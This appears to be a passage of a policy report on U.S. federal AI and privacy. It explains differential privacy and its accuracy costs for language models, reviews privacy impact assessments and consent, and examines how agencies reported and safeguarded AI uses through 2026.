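This works best when the sensitive value has its own field. In a doctor's letter, software first has to find each name, and it may miss some. The rest of the letter can also identify the claimant, like the bus driver with twins in the earlier example. If the agency uses the same stand-in across all its files, anyone who identifies a claimant in one file can find that person in the others. The agency could replace more of the text, but a disability summary without the illnesses would be useless.

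### How differential privacy works

Suppose an agency publishes the number of claimants with HIV in each town every month. One town has 40 in May and 39 in June. A neighbor who knows that Maria was the only claimant to leave, and that nobody joined, now knows her diagnosis. Withholding figures below 11, as Medicare does, would not have prevented this, because both counts are above that threshold.

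Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the results. Cynthia Dwork, who sat on GAO's panel, introduced it with three colleagues in 2006. Formally, a randomized procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if the following holds for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and for any set *S* of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

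Including or leaving out Maria's data can make any result at most e^*ε* times as likely. Epsilon (*ε*) measures how much privacy she could lose, so a smaller epsilon means stronger protection. Delta (*δ*) is a tiny extra allowance, which can be zero for a simple count.

The table shows the limits when delta is zero. The last column is for an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Maria is in the data.

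| Epsilon | Most that one person can multiply the chance of a result | Most certain the attacker can become that Maria is included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | About 3,000 | 99.97% |
| 16 | About 8.9 million | Over 99.999% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks are often much less successful. Still, a vendor who advertises "differential privacy" with an epsilon of 16 promises very little. The limits apply whatever the attacker already knows, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes, but removing names offers no such assurance.

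### Why small groups suffer most

To publish the May figure privately, the agency can add noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/*ε*. The chance of noise of size *x* is proportional to e^(−*ε*|*x*|), so small errors are more likely than large ones. Removing Maria lowers the true count by one, which shifts the distribution of possible published figures by one. That changes the likelihood of any published figure by a factor of at most e^*ε*, as the definition requires.

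The standard deviation of this noise, a measure of its typical size, is √2/*ε*. At an epsilon of 1, it is about 1.4, and the published figure falls between 37 and 43 about 95% of the time. The neighbor can no longer learn much from a drop of one, because the noise in the difference between the two months has a standard deviation of 2. At an epsilon of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14 and the 95% range is 10 to 70. This protects Maria much better, but the figure is then too imprecise to be of much use to a health official planning a clinic.

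The noise has to hide one person, so it is the same size for every town. At an epsilon of 0.1, its standard deviation is 0.35% of a count of 4,000, 35% of a count of 40, and more than three times a count of 4. In a village with four such claimants, the published figure would be below zero about a third of the time. The agency could combine several villages, but then there would be no published figure for each village.

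Each further release weakens privacy. If the agency publishes ten counts that could all include Maria, the epsilons of those counts add up. To keep the total at 1, it could give each count an epsilon of 0.1, which brings back the noise of 14. If it ignored the total and answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the answers to remove most of the noise.

Agencies and companies have used differential privacy for years, mostly for statistics or narrow tasks. NIST cites the Census Bureau as an example, and *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists its use for Windows usage data and for suggestions on Google's phone keyboard.

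Whatever the value of epsilon, differential privacy does not secure the original files. It also allows conclusions about groups, since drawing them is the purpose of statistics. If the figures show that nearly everyone who takes a certain drug has HIV, someone who sees Maria's prescription can guess her diagnosis even if her data was never included.

### Training a model privately

The same idea works for training. Private training usually handles a batch of *B* records at a time and changes the ordinary training step in two ways:

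new parameters = old parameters − *s* × (sum of clipped *g* + noise) / *B*

As before, *s* is the step size and *g* is one record's push on the parameters. "Clipped" means the software shrinks any push above a fixed size, which limits how far one record can move the model. The noise then makes it harder to tell whether any particular record was in the batch.

Large batches help because the examples' pushes on the model add up while the noise stays the same size. Google trained VaultGemma, a private language model, on 2,048 specialized chips with batches averaging about 518,000 passages. A small agency with 20,000 claims has nothing on that scale. OMB's advice to favor models "built with less data" is in tension with private training, which is generally less accurate with less data.

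Accuracy falls more for small groups here too. If 50 claims in an archive of a million involve a rare disease, their combined effect on the model may be too small to stand out from the noise. Unusual records also tend to have the largest individual effects, so clipping may reduce theirs the most.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* argues that this method protects against an attacker who has the model's parameters, while most users of a deployed model see only its answers. The developer therefore gives up accuracy to defend against an attack that may be impossible. This objection is weaker for federal agencies, which generally have to share the parameters of their custom models across government.

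Private training also does nothing for records that reach the model through retrieval, where access controls matter more.

### How much accuracy language models lose

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, using differential privacy from the start, with an epsilon of at most 2. It was the largest open model trained this way when they released it. They tested it on about a million passages from its training data and detected no memorization, while every version of Gemma that Google had trained without differential privacy showed some.

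The researchers estimate that privacy protection put VaultGemma about five years behind models trained without it. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for the similar-sized Gemma 3 and 6.0% for GPT-2, which dates from 2019. On a test of reasoning about social situations, it was only three points behind Gemma 3. VaultGemma's older design and training recipe may also explain some of the gap.

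The epsilon of 2 also protects less than it seems to, because it applies to one passage of 1,024 tokens rather than to one person. If someone's details appeared in five passages, the epsilon for that person could be as high as 10. The same document could appear up to seven times in the training data, and the researchers counted each copy separately.

An agency is more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to train one from scratch. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including some on subjects new to the model. They asked it to write articles on given topics, then used software to measure the share of its claims that the real articles supported.

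| Version of the model | AI topics: claims supported | Science topics: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with epsilon 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with epsilon 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The losses are small in absolute terms but large compared with the gains from fine-tuning. At an epsilon of 16, which guarantees almost no privacy in the worst case, private training erased about 80% of the improvement on AI topics and 60% on science. The result for AI topics was not statistically significant, but human reviewers of 30 topics also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

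The private models tended to state false facts, though Ramesh and colleagues had expected them to leave out rare ones. Noise in training spreads a model's predictions over more possible words, which may make wrong words more likely. GAO's panel counted false outputs as a privacy risk in their own right, so training this way can reduce one privacy risk while adding another. For example, a claims model might be unable to repeat Maria's diagnosis but invent a different one.

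In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the older GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and repeated each fact between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at 13 or below it learned none of the facts. The experiment was small, with only five facts at each level of repetition. Differential privacy is meant to keep a model from learning a detail from a single claim, but an agency would also want its model to learn a rule that applies to a few dozen rare cases.

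Some results are more encouraging. *LLM-CEG* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on clinical text and then tested on 50 everyday sentences. They were scored on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The ordinary model scored 179.9, while the privately trained models scored between 119.6 and 122.0. The ordinary model had fitted the clinical text so closely that its general language ability suffered, and private training seems to have limited this. But the test included no clinical sentences, so it doesn't show how well the models handle clinical text.

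*Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that adjusts the noise during training. The method achieved lower perplexity than the best alternative in every setting tested, and the improvement was about twice as large at an epsilon of 0.5 as at 8. But a model with low perplexity can still make false claims, which are the biggest concern for a benefits agency. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models often had better perplexity than ordinary ones and still made more false claims.

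They also found that private fine-tuning did not significantly damage what a model had already learned. An agency could therefore start with a general model and fine-tune it privately on its own claims. Sinha and colleagues criticize this approach because it leaves the original training data unprotected, but that data would not normally include the agency's files.

### Could OMB point agencies to NIST's guidelines?

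NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) on 6 March 2025, four weeks before OMB issued M-25-21. NIST wrote the guidelines to carry out a task in Executive Order 14110, which had been rescinded before the final version came out. GAO mentions the guidelines in a footnote but does not discuss whether OMB could use them to meet GAO's recommendation.

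NIST's guidelines, SP 800-226, should help an agency judge a vendor's promises. NIST gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody can be re-identified from a database if the agency uses the vendor's software. An official who has read the guidelines would know to ask what the epsilon is and what it covers.

Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023) describes how the draft arranged these questions in a pyramid. Epsilon is at the top, followed by the algorithms and whether the software implements them correctly. Access controls and the agency's assumptions about whom it can trust with the raw data form the base. They matter because a small epsilon gives little protection if anyone in the building can open the original files.

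The final version keeps the pyramid and describes "privacy hazards", or common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. One hazard concerns whom or what the guarantee protects. NIST treats protection for each user as the default, according to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a guide from the software vendor Captain Compliance. VaultGemma's guarantee protects each passage, so it would fall short of that default. NIST also supplies Python notebooks with worked examples.

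OMB could point agencies to the guidelines with an email to the Federal Privacy Council. That would meet only part of Recommendation 2, which covers "technological tools" and trade-offs. SP 800-226 deals only with differential privacy, and Near and colleagues said when they presented the draft that comparisons with other techniques were outside its scope. An official choosing between tokenization and differential privacy would need to look elsewhere. The guidelines also predate VaultGemma and the evidence on false statements. Werner (2025), in *NIST Releases Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, writes that no certification scheme existed yet, so agencies must still check vendors' claims themselves.

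NIST also can't decide how much accuracy a benefits agency should give up, but OMB could at least tell agencies how to approach that decision. An agency that has to train a model on personal records would test it with and without the privacy protection, count false statements as well as missed answers, and report the results separately for its smallest groups.

For high-impact AI, these results would fit in the AI impact assessment, which already has to cover both the expected benefit and the effects on privacy. For example, a fraud model might catch 90 of every 100 false claims without differential privacy and 84 with an epsilon of 2 for each claimant. The official who signs the assessment could then decide whether the protection is worth missing six more false claims in every 100.

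## What are people told about AI that uses their data?

Federal agencies publish a lot about their AI, but most of it would not tell someone whether an agency had used AI on their records. The best place to explain how a system uses personal data is the privacy impact assessment (PIA), which agencies still write under OMB guidance from 2003. GAO rated OMB's AI guidance "partially addressed" on public understanding of AI and on transparency about sensitive data, and both ratings are fair. GAO also wants people to understand "what they are consenting to", but people often have no choice about giving the government their data.

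### What agencies have to publish

Suppose a claimant wants to know whether an agency used AI to summarize her disability claim. She could look for these documents:

| Document | What she could learn | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy (large agencies) | The agency's most important AI uses and its general plans for managing privacy risk | How a particular system uses claim files |
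| Compliance plan | How the agency intends to follow M-25-21 | Individual systems |
| AI use case inventory | That the agency has a model for summarizing claims | Whether the agency used it on her claim |
| Summaries of waivers and determinations | Why the agency exempted a high-impact system from a rule, or decided that a listed use was not high-impact | Systems that needed neither |
| Privacy Act notice | What the claim files contain, who may receive them, and how to correct them | Any mention of AI |
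| PIA | How the system collects, stores and shares personal information | What the model might infer or reveal |

The AI impact assessment is missing from the table because OMB does not require agencies to publish it, even though agencies must use it to document how high-impact AI could affect the public's privacy. The claimant would probably have to file a Freedom of Information Act request to read it.

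GAO based both ratings mainly on the AI strategies. Vought wants these to be understandable and to explain how investments in AI benefit the American people. GAO objected that the strategies don't have to describe AI's limitations and privacy risks. It also counted OMB's advice on training federal staff toward the public's understanding of AI, though the connection between the two is weak.

GAO did not mention the inventories or the published reasons for waivers when it explained the transparency rating, even though these reveal more about particular systems than a strategy does. OMB therefore deserves more credit for publication than GAO gave it. But OMB dropped the 2024 requirement to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, so "partially addressed" still seems right.

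### What two published assessments disclose

The Treasury Department's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026) covers the business version of OpenAI's chatbot. According to the assessment, OpenAI does not train its models on Treasury's data. The system deletes uploaded files after 48 hours and chats after 30 days, but Treasury's security center receives the prompts, the conversations and the names of uploaded files. Staff must take a course on acceptable use before using the chatbot.

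The assessment gives much less detail about whose data goes into the system. Staff may use the chatbot on "all but the highest sensitivity data sets", yet Treasury describes the personal information in the system as "restricted to" the names and work email addresses of its employees and contractors. On a checklist of data types, Treasury also ticked a few items about staff accounts, such as IP addresses, but not taxpayer information or Social Security numbers.

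Treasury says that other systems originally collected any personal data in the prompts, and that those systems have their own assessments and notices. Suppose an employee pastes a taxpayer's letter into the chatbot to get a summary. The taxpayer would find no sign of this in the ChatGPT assessment and would have to look up the notice for the system that stored the letter. If that notice is older than the chatbot, it won't mention the chatbot either.

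If chats stay in the system for 30 days, it must sometimes hold more than staff contact details. Treasury could not have listed in advance everything staff might type, but it could have written that prompts may contain any information it has not prohibited, and given common examples. Its overview names one privacy risk, that staff might upload restricted information without authorization, though authorized uploads are presumably far more common.

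GSA (2026) was more candid in its June assessment of USAi, which gives GSA staff AI chat tools. GSA acknowledges that prompts and files may include information about the public, and calls this "a reasonably foreseen byproduct" of approved uses such as summarizing documents. It also lists "mission creep" as a risk.

GSA said on its form that individuals will receive notice before it collects or shares their information, but most of the notices it listed are training, on-screen guidance and rules for its own staff. For other people named in a prompt, it relies on existing privacy notices, much as Treasury does. In its table of data recipients, GSA identifies the companies behind the models only as "AI Service Providers".

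Treasury and GSA also treated similar tools differently under the Privacy Act. Treasury applied an existing notice to its chatbot's account records. GSA concluded that no notice applied because it does not regularly retrieve personal information by name or another identifier. GAO's panel worried about inconsistent PIAs, and these two PIAs are an example, though they can't show how common the problem is.

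### Why a PIA for AI goes out of date

A PIA describes a system as it was when officials signed the form. In 2024, OMB asked the public how to improve PIAs, and several respondents explained why this is a particular problem for AI.

The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, pointed to "data drift", in which the data a model receives gradually becomes less like the data it was trained on. For example, a filter that removes diagnoses from claim summaries might start to miss them after doctors adopt a new reporting form. The agency's assessment of the filter would then be wrong, even though the agency had bought nothing and changed no code.

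The purposes of AI tools also change. Treasury bought its chatbot for "a broad spectrum of use cases", so an employee can put it to a new use without a purchase or new data collection that would trigger a privacy impact assessment. The vendor may also replace the model behind the chatbot.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, added that AI can make it very hard to trace how data moves through an agency. The group wants PIAs to cover any output that might expose what someone put into the system. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained that PIAs tend to describe one system when data flows between several. The Treasury and GSA assessments have this weakness, since both refer readers to other systems' documents for much of the information readers would want.

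The Office of Management and Budget's general policy, Circular A-130, already addresses part of the problem by requiring agencies to update a privacy impact assessment (PIA) when changes to the technology or to their own practices alter the privacy risks. But Westby, Dean and colleagues wrote on behalf of a computing society, in *Comments in Response to US Office of Management & Budget* (2024), that no review process checks whether a PIA missed a major risk or whether its safeguards worked. They noted that agencies regularly review cybersecurity assessments to check for such problems.

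HHS (2025), the federal health department, entered "N/A" as the next assessment date for its own ChatGPT system and gave an expiration date of 1 January 2100. The 2100 date may be a placeholder that the software required, but the form still sets no real deadline for reassessing the system.

Agencies also start some PIAs too late to influence a system's design. In a GAO survey cited by EPIC, only 6 of 24 agencies said they always started them early enough.

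### How much say the public gets

GAO's panel reported that agencies are unsure what kind of public engagement a privacy impact assessment (PIA) requires when a system uses AI. OMB's 2003 guidance generally requires agencies to make PIAs "publicly available". Privacy Act notices involve more public engagement because agencies also invite comments on them.

M-25-21 suggests several ways to consult the public, including hearings and watching people try out a system. These are only recommendations, and the requirement to let people give feedback covers only high-impact AI, "where appropriate". A privacy official assessing a new chatbot has to publish the result but may choose whether to consult people. Asking people questions may also require OMB's clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and Vought encourages agencies to check with OMB first.

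More consultation could help, because the people affected often notice harms that officials miss, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology. But an open invitation to comment may attract hardly anyone. The World Privacy Forum counted 487 documents mentioning the Privacy Act in one year of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It considers the notices one of the act's successes, but said the public ignores most of them. An agency would probably learn more by showing a draft assessment to 20 claimants than by posting it for everyone.

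GAO's recommendations do not include the panel's point about consulting the public. Recommendation 2 covers identifying AI risks in privacy impact assessments and informing the public.

### The reform that OMB started in 2024

Executive Order 14110 tasked OMB with requesting ideas on PIAs. OMB published the request in the Federal Register (2024) on 30 January, with 11 questions and a deadline of 1 April. The questions covered AI's inferences, re-identification and consent, how to make PIAs easier to find and read, and how to avoid duplicating work between PIAs and the new AI impact assessments.

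Two provisions of the 2003 guidance show why it needs revision. The first is its definition of identifiable information. As Westby and colleagues pointed out, the definition covers indirectly identifying data only if it is data "by which an agency intends to identify specific individuals". Circular A-130 covers information that is merely "linkable" to a person. Under the 2003 definition, an agency that did not intend to identify the patients in the table of hospital visits with the names removed could argue that it did not need a PIA for the table, however easily someone else could use AI to identify them.

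The second provision concerns personal data from commercial or public sources. An agency needs a PIA if it systematically adds such data to its own systems, but not for "merely querying" the source occasionally with existing technology. In 2003, such a query probably meant an employee looking someone up. Today an AI agent could look up 10,000 people in a day without the agency copying the database. Buying the AI agent might require a PIA, but officials could argue that each later search uses existing technology.

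Commenters proposed changes of several kinds:

- **Finding and reading PIAs.** The Center for Democracy & Technology and EPIC both wanted a central, searchable collection. The center also asked for a standard format and plain-language summaries, with each system's PIA and AI impact assessment listed together.
- **More detail.** EPIC wanted agencies to name their vendors. One of its lawyers had called PIAs "notoriously bad" at identifying the data sets behind a system, according to EPIC's *OMB wants public input on privacy impact assessments* (2024).
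- **Coverage of AI.** EPIC proposed requiring a PIA whenever an agency buys or uses AI. The World Privacy Forum proposed that every PIA and Privacy Act notice state whether AI is involved, including AI that contractors use.
- **Follow-up.** Westby and colleagues asked for periodic reviews of whether safeguards work. They also found that much of the PIA guidance on agencies' websites was more than ten years old.
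- **Overlap.** The World Privacy Forum wanted privacy and AI officials to work jointly on assessments that need both. The center wanted agencies to record each shared risk once and refer to it in the other assessment.

The forum's disclosure proposal offers the most benefit for the least work, because one sentence in the Privacy Act notice would answer much of the claimant's question. EPIC's rule is harder to justify applying to every system, since it would require a privacy impact assessment for NASA's rock-selection tool. EPIC argues that buying a model trained on personal data counts as collecting that data, which is a stronger reason to assess chatbots than to assess rovers.

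The GAO panel's proposals include some of these ideas, but the two groups were not fully independent. Jeramie Scott, the contact for EPIC's comments, later sat on the panel.

OMB's *Protecting privacy when federal agencies use commercially available information* (October 2024) listed the PIA request among OMB's efforts to manage AI risks. In November, OMB officials told GAO that they had reviewed the comments but had no plan yet to issue new guidance. They intended to do more research and talk further with agencies. As of January 2026, they had given GAO no update.

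President Trump had rescinded the executive order by then, but OMB's authority did not depend on it, because the E-Government Act requires OMB to issue guidance on what PIAs must contain. OMB's caution was reasonable seven months after the comments closed, but it is harder to defend after another 14 months, during which agencies adopted general-purpose chatbots and OMB wrote a new AI memorandum that still cites the 2003 guidance. Treasury cited the same guidance as a basis for its ChatGPT assessment in 2026.

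### When consent is a real choice

Recommendation 2 calls for ways to ensure that people who interact with agencies' AI "understand what they are consenting to". That suits some uses well, such as the AI "scribe" that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is introducing to capture details of medical appointments so that clinicians spend less time on paperwork. VA's *Ambient artificial intelligence AI scribe assistance to roll out* says that taking part is optional and that opting out won't affect care or benefits.

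An AI scribe is worth explaining to patients because they can act on what they learn. Air Force Times described a Navy veteran whose nurse asked whether he was comfortable with the use of AI at an appointment. To give a meaningful answer, a patient needs to know what the tool records, who keeps the recording, and for how long.

GAO overlooked a passage in OMB memo M-25-21 that comes close to what GAO wants. Under the memo, people in an AI pilot should be able to opt in and out, when possible, "with sufficient notice to make an informed decision". OMB could extend this to every use of AI that people are free to refuse.

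People are often not free to refuse to give an agency their data. The law requires them to file tax returns. A disability claimant can decline to provide her medical records, but the agency will probably deny her claim. A clearer explanation of the AI would not give her a choice. Adding a consent box to the claim form could leave her worse off, because the agency could later cite it as proof that she had agreed.

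The recommendation also covers only people who "interact with" the technology, and the claimant never interacts with the model that summarizes her file. VA's patients are in a similar position with VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, two general chat tools that staff can use for work involving patient information. VA's inspector general (OIG) found that VA had not identified either tool as high-impact, and that leaders compared them to search engines. M-25-21's rules on human review and public feedback therefore don't apply to the tools.

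When people have to hand over their data, they need protections that don't depend on their agreement. The agency could tell the claimant in her decision letter that AI summarized her file, since she probably wouldn't see a strategy on its website. It could also limit what it does with the data, for example by requiring a new review before it uses claim files to train a model for another purpose. If the summary left out a diagnosis, she would need to be able to appeal to someone who reads the original file.

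Consent still has a role in decisions about secondary uses of data. The agency could ask claimants whether it may train a model on their files, and process their claims the same way whatever they answer. Claimants would then have a real choice, though training only on volunteers has drawbacks.

### Model cards, continuing PIAs and consent records

The model cards that GAO's panel wanted agencies to publish would help researchers and auditors but do little for the claimant, because a card describes the model, not how the agency uses it. Two agencies could publish identical cards for the same chatbot even if one used it for press releases and the other for medical records. Publishing the cards would at least take little work, since agencies already have to request them or similar documents when they buy large language models.

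The panel also proposed ongoing privacy impact assessments (PIAs), which agencies would revisit whenever new risks appeared. Circular A-130 already requires updates, but agencies lack a clear trigger for them. Rewriting the whole assessment after every software update would create a lot of paperwork and probably add little analysis.

OMB could tie PIA updates to a "significant modification", the trigger M-25-21 uses for reassessing high-impact AI. The term covers changes to a system, or to how an agency uses it, that make earlier evaluations misleading. For a PIA, these could include a new type of personal data, a new purpose, or a new model that leaks more in testing. Smaller changes could go in a dated log attached to the assessment. The panel thought AI could help draft PIAs under human oversight, which would make updates easier, but someone would still have to check that the data flows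 as the draft describes.

Its third idea was to attach a machine-readable record of consent to people's data. A patient's file might carry a tag that allows its use for treatment but not for training AI. Before training began, software would read the tags and leave out every file without permission. This would prevent some accidental reuse. A patient who changed their mind could update the tag, but the change would not affect a model already trained on the file.

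GAO adds that such records could also help prevent re-identification. They could stop an agency from combining two data sets when the tags forbid it, but an outsider could still ignore the tags and match a published table with social media profiles.

For data that people must provide, the tag could record permitted uses instead of consent, based on the law and the agency's notice. A claim file might be marked for deciding the claim and detecting fraud, and any other use would require approval. The data traceability plans that M-25-21 requires already cover "key metadata" where relevant, meaning descriptive details such as the data's source. OMB could add permitted uses to those details.

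## What have agencies done about privacy and AI in practice?

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories, but public records don't show how many involve personal information or how well agencies protect it. Some agencies have added privacy checks for AI. Others missed the April 2026 deadline for putting safeguards on high-impact AI, or avoided the requirements by reclassifying a system. GAO's March 2026 report covers OMB's guidance, not agencies' practices, so most of the evidence here comes from agencies' disclosures and from the journalists and researchers who compared them.

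### What the 2025 inventories show

According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies reported 69% more AI uses in 2025 than in 2024, and about five times as many as in 2023. Part of the increase reflects fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects, as FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains. Excluding NASA, the government still added about 1,000 uses.

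The total also includes many AI uses that aren't in full operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tabulation of OMB's combined file, counts 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 in development or being bought, and 314 retired. The stage of the rest is unclear.

The table gives the figures that matter most for privacy.

| Question | Answer for 2025 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
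| How many AI uses did agencies report? | 3,611 | Excludes the Defense Department and intelligence agencies |
| How many are high-impact? | 445 (12%) | Agencies classify their own systems |
| How many involve PII? | No total from Brookings or AI Analytics | OMB asks only about PII that the agency maintains |
| How many have a PIA? | No total from Brookings or AI Analytics | OMB asks only for a link to a public PIA |
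| How many high-impact uses have an AI impact assessment? | 37 completed, 91 in progress | No answer for the other 317 |

VA and the Justice Department account for 74% of the high-impact uses. HHS reported more AI uses than any other agency (447) but classified only two as high-impact.

Many of the blanks in agencies' reporting on safeguards for high-impact AI are legitimate, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires those answers only for high-impact AI that is fully deployed. At VA, for example, only 90 of about 215 high-impact uses were deployed in April 2026. AI Analytics writes that "roughly seven in ten agencies" have said nothing about the safeguards, but its figures count systems, not agencies.

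A fairer figure comes from Brookings, which found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An agency could properly have answered "in progress" in January, because the safeguards were not due until April, but that deadline did not excuse leaving the answer blank.

The missing PIA links are even harder to interpret because the form doesn't distinguish between the reasons for a blank. It could mean that the system didn't need a PIA, that the agency never wrote one, or that it wrote one and didn't publish it.

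The best available figure on how often agencies' AI uses involve personally identifiable information (PII) comes from the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) 2024 inventory. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, 23% of the uses listed involved PII and 63% were not labeled either way. Among the labeled uses, 62% involved PII. The true share across all uses could be well above 23%, but most of the unlabeled projects were new or retired, so they may not resemble the rest.

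### Everyday chatbots that the inventories barely describe

OMB lets agencies report 20 common commercial uses of AI collectively, unless a use is high-impact. These include drafting documents, summarizing long reports, transcribing interviews, and searching for agency information. An agency certifies that it has such uses but does not have to describe each one in full, so it may never have to answer the question about PII for them.

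This saves agencies from filing a separate entry for every word processor, but it also hides some of the uses most likely to involve personal information. A caseworker who pastes a claimant's letter into a chatbot and asks for a reply is using AI to draft a document. The search tool described earlier, which could show a curious caseworker who in a town has HIV, might count as "searching for agency information".

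An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025, FedScoop reported. The Social Security Administration (SSA) introduced a chatbot in April 2025 for writing, summarizing, research and coding, according to Government Executive's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees* (2025).

OMB's 2025 form also dropped a useful privacy field. DHS's 2024 inventory recorded whether the senior privacy official had assessed each use, according to DHS AI Explorer's *Glossary*. Restoring the field would show where privacy staff had been involved, including in projects that never needed a PIA.

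GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agencies' AI inventories it checked for fiscal year 2022. Reporting has since improved, but Brookings still found offices in the same agency classifying similar tools differently.

### What agencies' plans say about privacy

Agencies had to publish compliance plans by 30 September 2025, and large agencies also had to publish AI strategies. Soon after the deadline, FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found roughly 20 plans and 14 strategies, but it found neither document for nine of the roughly two dozen large agencies. A government shutdown began the day after the deadline, and two of the nine mentioned it when FedScoop asked.

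The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) made one of the clearest changes on privacy when it updated its privacy policy to require a "privacy threshold assessment" for AI that processes sensitive information or PII, followed by a PIA where applicable. A threshold assessment is a short screening to decide whether a system needs a full PIA. The E-Government Act already required the PIA, but the screening should catch projects whose managers wrongly assume they don't need one. The screening won't show what a model might memorize or infer.

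DHS has more elaborate procedures. According to FedScoop, it created a risk management framework for AI and a detailed process for granting waivers. But early in 2025, the department's inspector general had reported that DHS lacked adequate ways to monitor whether its AI complied with privacy requirements, and blamed "resource challenges", according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. Another OMB memorandum would not give the DHS Privacy Office more staff. The audit also found confusion about the office's reviews of whether technology complies with the law, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

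A DHS agreement with the Internal Revenue Service also gives little detail. The two agencies agreed to share tax information about people suspected of being in the country illegally. Any use of that information for AI must be disclosed to the IRS Office of Safeguards to make sure it meets safeguard requirements, but the agreement doesn't elaborate, according to Axios' *DHS crashes into Trump's AI in government roadmap* (2025). That leaves it unclear what the office should check, such as whether a model could memorize tax records.

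The Social Security Administration (SSA) is especially relevant because it holds disability claims like those in this report's examples. Its compliance plan cited problems with data and IT infrastructure as barriers to using AI. SSA describes its strategy as covering business value, workforce skills, technology, data and oversight. In August 2026, it asked industry for ideas on an agency-wide AI strategy and listed five areas of interest, including "trust and accountability", MeriTalk reported. Oversight and accountability could include privacy, but neither summary mentions it by name.

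In the 2022 survey described earlier, 20 of 24 large agencies told GAO that they found it hard to apply privacy requirements to new technology, often because they lacked guidance or expertise. In July 2025, GAO published a study of generative AI at 12 agencies, including DHS, VA and OPM. Officials at 10 of them said that existing federal policy, such as policy on data privacy, could be an obstacle to using generative AI.

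The second finding could support GAO's call for clearer guidance or a call for looser rules. Clearer guidance would help if officials avoid a useful tool because they can't tell whether the privacy rules allow it, but more examples from OMB would change little if they understand the rules and find them restrictive. All 12 agencies in the study had already reported using generative AI, so it can't show how many other agencies were deterred from using it at all.

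### The December 2025 deadline

Agencies had until 29 December 2025 to update their privacy policies for AI where necessary and to write a policy on generative AI. OMB's inventory form doesn't cover either task, and FedScoop counted compliance plans and strategies instead. The published policies show that some agencies acted, but not how many finished on time.

OPM had revised its privacy policy and issued interim guidance on generative AI by the time it published its compliance plan. The Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) supplements M-25-21 and is meant to adapt as the technology changes. The policy's file is in a February 2026 web folder, but that may be the date of upload rather than adoption.

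CSOSA, a much smaller agency, supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC. Its AI policy, *PS 2040 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), lists the agency's general privacy policy among its references. OMB expects AI policies to rely on general privacy policies in this way, but this works only if the agency has also updated its general policy to deal with AI.

### The April 2026 deadline

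Agencies' response to the deadline for high-impact AI is better documented. By 3 April 2026, they had to follow OMB's minimum practices for each high-impact system, obtain an exception, or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* draws on inquiries to 28 agencies, some of which did not respond.

VA filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact AI uses and moved four others out of deployment. The Labor Department said it had no active systems that broke the rules. Its only high-impact use was a tool that removes PII from documents. That classification is sensible because a missed name could expose someone.

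A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact AI system had proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the system's monitoring and independent review as incomplete. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for two high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact system.

Even VA's answers are hard to verify. When AI Analytics rebuilt its tally from OMB's file in August, it found only 37 completed impact assessments across the government. Either OMB's file did not include VA's update, or many of VA's 90 entries described unfinished work.

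DHS, Justice, HHS, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updated AI inventories when FedScoop published an earlier article. DHS posted one in July that filled in most of the missing information on safeguards. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department also changed the status of several systems in ways that reduced what it had to disclose.

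- **Traveler identity.** Customs and Border Protection (CBP) decided that a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity was not high-impact after all. It gave no reason and deleted the answers about safeguards that it had already provided.
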